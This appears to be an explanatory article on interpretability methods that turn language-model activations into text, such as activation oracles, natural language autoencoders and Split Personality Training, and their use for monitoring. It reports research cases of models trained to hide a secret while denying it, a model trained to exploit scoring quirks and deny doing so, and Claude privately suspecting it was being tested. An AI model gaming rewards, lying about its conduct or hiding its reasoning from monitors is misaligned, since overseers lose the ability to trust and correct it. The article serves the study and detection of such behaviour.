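A probe answers a single question chosen in advance. LatentQA, an approach introduced in 2024, trains a language model, called the decoder, to take in activations and answer many questions about them in words. Researchers get the correct answers for training from the text that produced the activations. For instance, if that text instructed the original model to act as a pirate, the decoder could learn to report this from the activations.

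*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the idea to questions and activations unlike those in training. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. Researchers run the original model on a text, save one activation vector per token from a single layer, insert these vectors at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt, and add a question in ordinary language, which the oracle answers (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). Some oracles could report information that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that was not stated in the text, although the oracles had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

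It can be hard to tell what such an answer is based on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Part of the usual training encourages this by having the oracle predict the tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. For example, an oracle that recovers a question about Australia's capital can answer "Canberra" from its own knowledge, even if the original model computed only "Sydney". It could also repeat the misconception that the capital is Sydney, since it was first trained to predict the same human text. One control would be to give another copy of the model the text itself and measure how often its answers match the oracle's.

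An oracle's failure to report something is also weak evidence that the activations lack it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes information present in the activations from information the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers for training. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation vector *h*, and another copy turns the description back into a vector *ĥ*. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions more likely when they lead to a small squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Both copies first train on summaries of the text, because otherwise the first copy writes nonsense. The reconstructions account for 30 to 40%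 of the variation in the activations after this initial training, and 60 to 80% by the end of reinforcement learning.

This training rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt, whether or not they are true. The descriptions sometimes contain false details about the text. For example, the description of a passage on a historical dynasty may claim that the passage mentions a particular king when it does not. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

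The researchers could confirm some descriptions by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. Another description indicated that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and added the resulting change to the activations, the rhyme changed about half the time.

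Other descriptions indicated that Claude suspected, but did not say, that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify these descriptions, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. They found that the suspicion appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often once they had made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something related to testing, but it doesn't establish that any single description is correct.

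### Planted secrets and a second persona

Researchers can test these methods against a known answer by giving a model a secret. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. An auditor who hasn't been told the secret then tries to find it from the model's outputs or activations. Some of the most effective methods needed only outputs, such as writing the first words of a confession and letting the model continue.

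In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a second persona to report what a model's first persona has done. The second persona consists of additional weights that stay switched off while the model answers a user. The researchers then switch them on and add an instruction to review the answer honestly, and the persona writes a report ending in "pass" or "fail". To produce training examples, the original model gives answers under a neutral instruction and under one that invites bad behaviour. Another model reads these answers and writes the kind of report the persona should give.

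The test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in how a scoring system rates answers, and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations in brackets. Half of the answers in the test exploited a quirk.

| Who reviews the answers | Exploiting answers flagged | Normal answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the second persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
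| The original Llama 3.3, from the text alone | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Second persona, reading the answer afresh | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Second persona, using the activations from the original answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% with nearly 0% for the model without the persona. But that model passed every answer, so its comparable average is 50%. The original Llama is a better comparison, but it had no training as a reviewer, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The persona's written reports are stronger evidence because they often named the quirk behind an answer, even though the persona's training examples included none of the quirks.

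In the last two rows, the persona did better when the added weights were active while it reread the whole exchange than when it worked from the activations left by the original answer. It shares nearly all its weights with the model it reviews, so its knowledge of the quirks could come from those weights rather than from the activations. The method seems to bring out knowledge the model had learned to conceal, but it is less clear that the persona reports what the model was computing as it wrote.

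These tests also don't show how the method would handle a mistake the model copies from human text. The tested model had been trained to exploit the quirks and conceal them, so an honest reviewer had something to report. A model that gives a popular wrong answer because people often write it isn't concealing anything, and a persona trained on reports of misconduct might not flag the answer.

### Use at Anthropic

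Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which gives developers a practical reason to read activations. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a full account of how models work and towards safety research that can be useful within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes its written reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour.

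Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the published results, in which a description can point investigators in the right direction but get the details wrong.

### Questions that no person can check

In every scored test, the researchers already had the right answers. Mallen and colleagues used hard questions to stand in for questions beyond human knowledge, but their hard addition problems only had larger numbers. They explain that experiments in areas where experts struggle are impractical because there would be no true answers to compare with the probe's.

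A probe that tracked what well-informed people believe could also have passed the test, since its answers would match Alice's on every question and differ from Bob's wherever he was wrong.

The missing test would use questions whose answers a model has worked out but no person can check. Even if a later proof or measurement settled some of them, it would be hard to tell whether a wrong answer from the probe meant that the probe had misread the model's activations or that the model did not know the answer.
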